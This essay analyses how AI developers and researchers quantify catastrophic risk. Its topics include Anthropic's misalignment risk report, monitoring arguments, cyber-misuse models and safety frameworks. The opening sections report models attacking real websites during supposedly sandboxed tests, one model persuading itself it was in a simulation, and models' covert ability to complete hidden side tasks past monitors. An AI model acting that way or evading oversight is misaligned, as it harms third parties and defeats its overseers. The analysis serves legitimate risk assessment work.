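Anthropic published its August report on the 14th. The September system card repeats that the misalignment rating rose because of greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low" for the pathways they covered, but chose "low" out of caution.

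Doubt can reasonably raise a rating even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 2% if they contain a serious flaw. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.03%. If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk becomes about 0.21%, seven times as high, although the most likely estimate is still 0.01%. Mowshowitz would also have chosen "low", because he thought the whole model of the risk was too uncertain to justify anything lower.

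In the incidents, models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended internet access, three of which led to attacks on real websites. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who had questioned Anthropic about the incidents, the first one happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

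In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were always trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

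The incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about hidden goals. Part of the company's case was that a model would have to attempt sabotage several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if all ten happen where nobody checks the transcripts, making more attempts doesn't raise the chance of detection. Mowshowitz used the late discovery to ask whether Anthropic would notice if its models behaved much worse.

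The models had also changed since February. The new report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, which were both more capable than Opus 4.6. Axios quotes a passage in which Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. If Anthropic had given a number in each report and broken down the change, outsiders could have seen how much of the increase in risk came from the incidents and how much from stronger models.

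Anthropic raised one of its February ratings retrospectively because of a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web, contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over 11 months while the filters against biological weapons were off. The filters were already off when Anthropic made the February assessment, so "very low" had rested on a false belief about its safeguards. In the misalignment case, Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less sure of its arguments, but both changes look the same in a table of ratings.

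### Multiplying words

In August, Anthropic set out its misalignment assessment almost as a calculation. It defined the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It separated harm through the eight pathways it had studied from harm through other pathways, and misalignment that arises naturally during training from misalignment that someone introduces deliberately.

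For natural misalignment and the eight pathways, Anthropic distinguished three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it appears across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is:

*probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated*

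Anthropic's arguments supply words for most of these values.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No word | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | Included on the left | Low |

The formula is correct, and it helps readers see which belief each part of the assessment depends on. But a reader can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" without first turning the words into numbers. For unknown pervasive misalignment, leaving harm aside, if "very low" means 1% and "somewhat low" means 30%, the product is 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. If the words mean 0.01% and 10%, the product is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

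The two results differ by a factor of 300. Most of the difference comes from the two readings of "very low", which are a factor of 100 apart. Neither reading is absurd, and experiments on probability words suggest that readers would disagree even more widely than the authors intended. No word describes the expected harm. If the person with the higher figures also expected ten times as much harm, the two risk estimates would differ by a factor of 3,000.

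Anthropic rated one part of the total risk, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so this rating alone makes the total at least "low". In that case, the total would have been "low" even without the extra caution about the incidents. Alternatively, Anthropic may have used "low" in its looser sense, which includes "very low". A reader can't tell which explanation is right.

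Mowshowitz also objects to the "somewhat low" in the table. Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He answers that if a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody had noticed, the safeguards would probably have failed already. The relevant fraction is therefore the one for a world with such undetected misalignment, not the one for a typical model.

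An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being detected. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this claim is wrong.

| | Claim is right (95%) | Claim is wrong (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pervasive misalignment | 0.1% | 10% |
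| Fraction of harm left unmitigated | 10% | 90% |

On average, the probability of pervasive misalignment is about 0.6% and the unmitigated fraction is 14%. The correct combined figure is about 0.46%, more than five times the roughly 0.08% an assessor would get by multiplying these averages, because safeguards fail in the same world where misalignment is likely. If pervasive misalignment occurred, about 77% of the harm would remain, which is too much to call "somewhat low". The shuttle's paired seals had the same problem in cold weather.

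Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were wrong. Its September system card gives new evidence on those capabilities. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. The rating stayed at "low", which may well have been right, but readers can't tell how much stronger such evidence would have to be for the rating to change again.

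Anthropic claimed that its list of eight pathways covered the threats well enough. Mowshowitz found the list useful but doubted that ruling out these dangers would rule out the rest, because Anthropic had prepared specifically for the ones it listed. A fairer test would use dangers that its staff had not thought about in advance. Anthropic could add a margin for unnoticed dangers, like the one suggested for new spacecraft, but this would be easier with a numerical estimate than with a rating such as "low".

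### The case for relying on the written argument

Anthropic can reply that its assessment is in the written argument and that the rating is only a label. Bowman and his co-authors called the pilot a "risk report" because they wanted to describe the existing risk, not to argue that it met a predetermined level. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. A single probability would have conveyed very little of what he and his co-authors learned.

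According to Bowman and colleagues, work on the pilot also led Anthropic to change how it trained its models so that their written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. Because Anthropic had published its argument, METR could identify the step it doubted, ask for unpublished evidence and recommend specific improvements. If Anthropic had published only a figure such as 0.1%, METR could have called it too low or too high, but would have had much less to correct.

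Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to defend them. The August report contained information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic could have kept to itself, and he expected any company to have made mistakes at least as bad. His objections to individual claims support this defence, since he could make them only because Anthropic had published its reasoning in numbered steps. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

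A detailed argument still does not establish how large the risk is. Two readers could accept all of Anthropic's claims about monitoring and covert capabilities, yet one could estimate the risk at 1 in 330 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Lovingood's list of reasons to trust the shuttle's engines has the same limitation.

The label also affects people who never read the argument. The August report is 186 pages long, and press coverage led with the one-word change in the label. Even a careful reader could not have worked out the new label from the argument alone. By Mowshowitz's account, the August argument supported "very low" for the pathways it covered, but Anthropic published "low".

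## Attempts to estimate AI risk in numbers, and the rules that ask for them

Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's "low" or OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" how much risk each company accepted. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to express such risks as numbers, and lawmakers have begun to specify what developers must document.

### Risk thresholds as a basis for capability thresholds

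Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that developers start from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. In one of their examples, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

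Under the proposal, a developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then model the routes from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. When a new model is ready, the developer tests whether it has reached the capability threshold and bases its decision mainly on the result.

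Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a certain attack. Analysts might estimate the chance at 1 in 50,000 for a model that can complete half the attack's steps alone, and 1 in 2,000 for a model that can complete all of them. They would set the capability threshold somewhere between half the steps and all of them. Testers would then only have to count the steps the next model completes.

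Koessler and her co-authors chose this indirect route because developers can test abilities far more reliably than they can estimate harm. They wanted risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and to be given more weight as they improved. Even a rough risk threshold is useful, because without one a company may tolerate a much larger risk from hacking than from biology without noticing, since its capability thresholds for the two have no common unit.

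Researchers have since done a good deal of work on the second step, modeling how abilities lead to harm, but developers have mostly not taken the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still usually express the risk they will accept through capability thresholds instead of likelihood and severity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes what is needed to turn verbal thresholds for hacking into probabilities using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by conditional probabilities.

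### From a list of hazards to a report card

NASA's analysts divided the shuttle into parts and estimated how often each would fail. Nobody can do this with a neural network, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the characteristics of the whole system and its surroundings.

The assessor first searches for hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society or the natural world it could affect. For each item, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm from success as well as from failure. For example, a system that plans well but misunderstands side effects could cause damage by competently carrying out a bad plan.

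Next, the assessor traces a causal pathway from each important hazard to its victims. For instance, a system's knowledge of psychology could help a criminal write convincing personal e-mails and obtain passwords to a payment company. This could lead to an outage and losses for the company's customers. The assessor notes the evidence and assumptions behind each link.

The assessor then uses tables of reference examples to assign the pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, each roughly an order of magnitude wide. A workbook combines the bands from all the pathways into a report card, which decision-makers are meant to read alongside other evidence.

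Numerical bands avoid a misleadingly exact figure, but they are wide. If the payment outage has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year and would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A reader can distinguish that from a risk of $1 billion a year, but not from one twice its size. A risk matrix has the same weakness, but with numerical bands the reader can at least see how wide they are.

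Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose broad coverage over depth, and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question". This suits a search for neglected dangers, but works less well for a release decision that depends on one or two pathways, because those need a more detailed model.

### A fraud estimate with ranges

Most of the detailed models of misuse multiply four factors: the number of people who attempt a crime, how often they try, how often they succeed, and the loss from each success. The example below uses invented figures for criminals who send fake invoices to small firms.

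| Factor | Without AI | With the model | Plausible range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,100 | None to 1.5 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 | None to 2 times |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $82.5 million | 1.1 to 9 times |

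The loss per success is realistic for reported crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,300 per complaint.

On the central figures, the model adds $42.5 million a year, because increases of 10%, 50% and 25% combine to slightly more than a doubling. It adds $4 million a year at the low ends of the ranges and $320 million at the high ends.

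The baseline is uncertain too. If each of its four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the loss without AI could plausibly be from $10 million to $160 million. Combining the extremes gives an added loss between $1 million and about $1.3 billion. That range is too wide to justify announcing that the model will cost small firms $42.5 million. But two analysts who disagree about the total can use the table to find out why. If they differ mainly about the number of attempts, for example, they can look for data on how many fake invoices firms receive.

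The table compares a world with AI to one without it, so it doesn't show the effect of a single release. If rival models would have caused 80% of the increase anyway, this release adds $8.5 million. Developers often prefer this smaller figure, which they call marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that marginal risk can hide a rising total when the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten releases raises losses by 10% over the previous level, every developer can call its contribution small even though losses grow to 2.6 times their original level. Koessler and colleagues add that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

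### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four factors to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The work comes mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that argues for numerical risk management in AI.

The researchers first estimated the expected yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as gaining entry or moving from one machine to another. They multiplied the conditional probabilities of these steps, as Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck did for the shuttle's tiles.

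They then asked how the factors would change for attackers with AI of a given ability. They measured ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts considered an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and estimated factors such as the chance that an attacker using it would gain entry.

Human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels, but the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their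 differences in a workshop and then answered again. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, so one expert's optimistic estimates were not combined with another's pessimistic ones.

This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

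According to the results, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI reduces the danger from state espionage.

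The ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, gives more reason to doubt the simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, three that are each 70% too low would make the total 37 times too low. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the humans were closer to the truth, the model may badly underestimate the risk in the other eight scenarios.

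The human estimates also had problems. Their average for the total loss was higher than three-quarters of the values the computer drew, so a minority of very high values largely determined it. Experts whose guesses are far from everyone else's should give wide ranges, but some did this consistently and others hardly at all. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

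Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI, and they left out any improvement in defences. The best model they considered solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks, and they treated an AI that could solve them all as a future case. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because models were scoring about 93%. Models have therefore almost reached the future case on one of the two tests, and researchers can begin to compare the predicted ransomware losses with small businesses' actual losses.

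### A dollar estimate for hacking and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues estimated the damage from public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They began with an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide losses from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, the model would add $67.9 billion, an increase of about 14%. Nearly three-quarters of this would come from common crimes such as phishing. The estimate does not account for the good AI tools that defenders also have against these crimes.

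They chose the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. They are more confident that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year, because this holds across the whole range they use for worldwide losses. But that benchmark, taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, is very low for this purpose, since any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed it if worldwide losses were $500 billion. The legal figure also refers to a single incident, as they acknowledge, while most of their total comes from many small crimes.

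The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from a limit on harm, because it then gives a target that someone could test. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

Anterola and colleagues write that the threshold they propose would stand even if their dollar estimates of harm changed. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could sometimes complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model had done this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Two years after Koessler's proposal, researchers who support it still considered a change in ability a firmer basis for a threshold than an estimate of harm.

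For biological weapons they give no estimate, because there is too little evidence. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, while the practical stages depend on materials and hands-on skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with those. If one unavoidable stage succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the whole attempt can't succeed more often than that, however good the planning. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger. The exercise did identify the experiments that someone would have to run before making an estimate.

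### Numerical limits in developers' own rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No framework used a combination of probability and severity to state how much risk the developer would accept.

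| Developer | Harm the framework aims to prevent | Probability the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| Meta | Described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated |
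| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

xAI's threshold looks like a numerical limit on risk, but it covers only severity. A company that accepted a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths and one that accepted a 1 in a million chance could both adopt it. It still makes comparison easier. An attack with a biological weapon that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition and fall short of OpenAI's.

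Meta describes the outcomes it wants to avoid in more detail than any other developer, but it commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The decision therefore depends on what other tools can already do. Before release, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate levels", but Stelling and colleagues found no definition of "moderate". Nvidia has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but they saw no sign that the company applies it to particular scenarios.

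The scores are debatable. They measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore, and they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the developer in third place. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators and covers more than the frameworks, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead. The absence of probabilities is a more reliable finding than the rankings, because it doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

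### Objections to failure probabilities for AI

Honeycutt's complaint about Artemis II, that NASA had too little data for a meaningful probability, applies more strongly to AI. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that some AI dangers have no precedent, but says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is limited because nuclear experts can draw on failure records for pumps and valves. Estimates for fraud or ransomware can draw on similar records, since both crimes existed before AI, but an estimate for losing control of an AI system relies almost entirely on judgement.

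Criminals also adapt, like the terrorists in Brown and Cox's objection. Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware gang Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files and now increasingly only steals them. They propose constantly revising the models and replacing those that no longer fit. A verbal rating goes out of date just as fast, but when a numerical model has separate factors, an analyst can at least see that the loss per attack has changed and leave the estimated number of attackers as it is.

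Unforeseen dangers pose a harder problem, because nobody can assign a probability to something nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) separates these from the more familiar dangers that people can list but can't attach odds to, and argues that advanced AI presents both. A systematic search like Wisakanto's may turn up some neglected dangers, but Murray and colleagues accept that completely novel threats need a different approach from theirs. Assessors therefore can't claim that the listed risks add up to the total, but they can still give an estimate such as "1 in 10,000 per year from these five pathways, with nothing included for others". A reader who sees a rating of "low" can't tell whether the assessor allowed for unlisted dangers or forgot them.

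Anterola's $67.9 billion is falsely precise. It has three significant figures, but the estimate of worldwide losses behind it is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the paper doesn't yet carry that uncertainty through the calculation. A range would better reflect that uncertainty, and Murray and colleagues calculate ranges. They also argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which works even when the numbers are poor, provided nobody mistakes them for measurements.

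Koessler and colleagues note that companies might distort their estimates to stay under a limit. This is easy in a long calculation, since an analyst who lowers each of five probabilities by 30% reduces the result by 83%, and each figure still looks reasonable on its own. They suggest using outside assessors, giving each step to a different person, and having regulators check the work. No single assessor could then steer the total, but if they all know which answer their employer wants, their errors will still multiply. NASA's optimistic booster figures came about under similar pressure. Ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because words are even easier to distort than numbers. But the problem is a good reason not to let one number decide a release, and it supports Koessler's choice to base decisions mainly on tests of ability.

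Legal liability gives companies another reason to avoid numbers. If a developer wrote that its model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100 deaths, and the deaths occurred, plaintiffs would cite that estimate in court. Stelling and colleagues grant that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. Their reply is persuasive from the public's point of view but unlikely to convince a company's lawyers. The incentive to be vague is stronger in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A law that required an estimate from every developer would at least remove the disadvantage of being the first to publish one.

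### Probabilities from surveys and interviews

People who work on AI do state probabilities of disaster, but usually for the whole world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%, including one covering weapons and cyberattacks and another covering inequality and unemployment.

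These figures and Anthropic's "low" describe different events over different periods, so they need not conflict. The survey covers every developer over five years and includes economic harms that a report on sabotage leaves out. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year. If the risk came equally from 50 major releases in that time, each would carry about a 1 in 475 chance. An expert could therefore accept the survey's figures and still call the risk from a particular release "low", or could think one reckless release accounted for most of the danger.

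The survey answers are also difficult to add up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The experts needn't have believed the total was that high, because many of the risks surely overlap. A cyberattack, for example, might also count as a dangerous capability. The answers also depend on how respondents applied the financial threshold for "catastrophic". Cybercrime already costs perhaps $500 billion a year, so a 20% rise would add $100 billion a year. A respondent who counted accumulated losses would reach the threshold much sooner than one who pictured a single event.

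Statements about extinction are even less connected to a release decision. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and a month later approves a model with a "low" risk rating. Such an estimate covers all future systems from all developers, often with no deadline, and may assume that governments respond badly, while the rating covers existing models and assumes particular safeguards. To compare them, one would have to ask the executive how much of the 10% comes from this model.

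No recorded disagreement about AI seems to match the one at NASA, where engineers put the chance of the same event on the same flight at 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Greenblatt's percentages covered years of future development, while Anthropic was rating its current models. The closest parallel may be the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts answered identical questions and sometimes differed more than tenfold, but that was not a disagreement between people. The lack of a recorded match is weak evidence that AI developers' staff agree with each other, because nobody appears to have published the result of asking them all for the probability of one defined harm from one release, as Feynman did at Marshall.

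### What the rules require and what an auditor could check

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a probability. Koessler and colleagues note that its provisions on the most capable general-purpose models require risk management that takes into account the "severity and probability" of the risks. A developer can do this without stating the probability as a number. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

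American state laws define the harm more exactly. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition identifies which events matter but sets no acceptable probability for them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes SB 53 as requiring "measurable" thresholds that trigger safeguards. A test score is measurable, so a developer could presumably meet this requirement with a capability threshold, without ever estimating the likelihood of harm.

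If a developer did publish an estimate, an auditor could check some parts of it much better than others.

| Part of the estimate | What an auditor could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | Repeat the tests under the same conditions | How closely the tests resemble real attacks |
| The safeguards | How often false identities pass vetting and misuse escapes monitoring | Whether attackers will find new methods |
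| Attempts and losses | Crime reports, insurance claims and surveys of victims | Unreported crimes, and how many people would start because of AI |
| The calculation | Whether the inputs produce the stated total | Whether the list of scenarios leaves out an important one |

Developers need to set rules in advance even for tests of ability. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of about a quarter. Performance on the simulated network attack also keeps improving as testers allow the model more computing power, so a developer could get a reassuring score of zero by stopping early. Anterola and colleagues would set the number of attempts and the limit on computing power beforehand.

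Outsiders can already run tests like these, but to check the safeguards they would need the developer's records of failed vetting, compromised accounts and successful tricks. Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to demand such records to enforce a common standard. Without them, an auditor could confirm that a model can break into a simulated company network, but not that its developer had reduced criminals' access to 1.5%, the level needed to meet a $1 billion limit.
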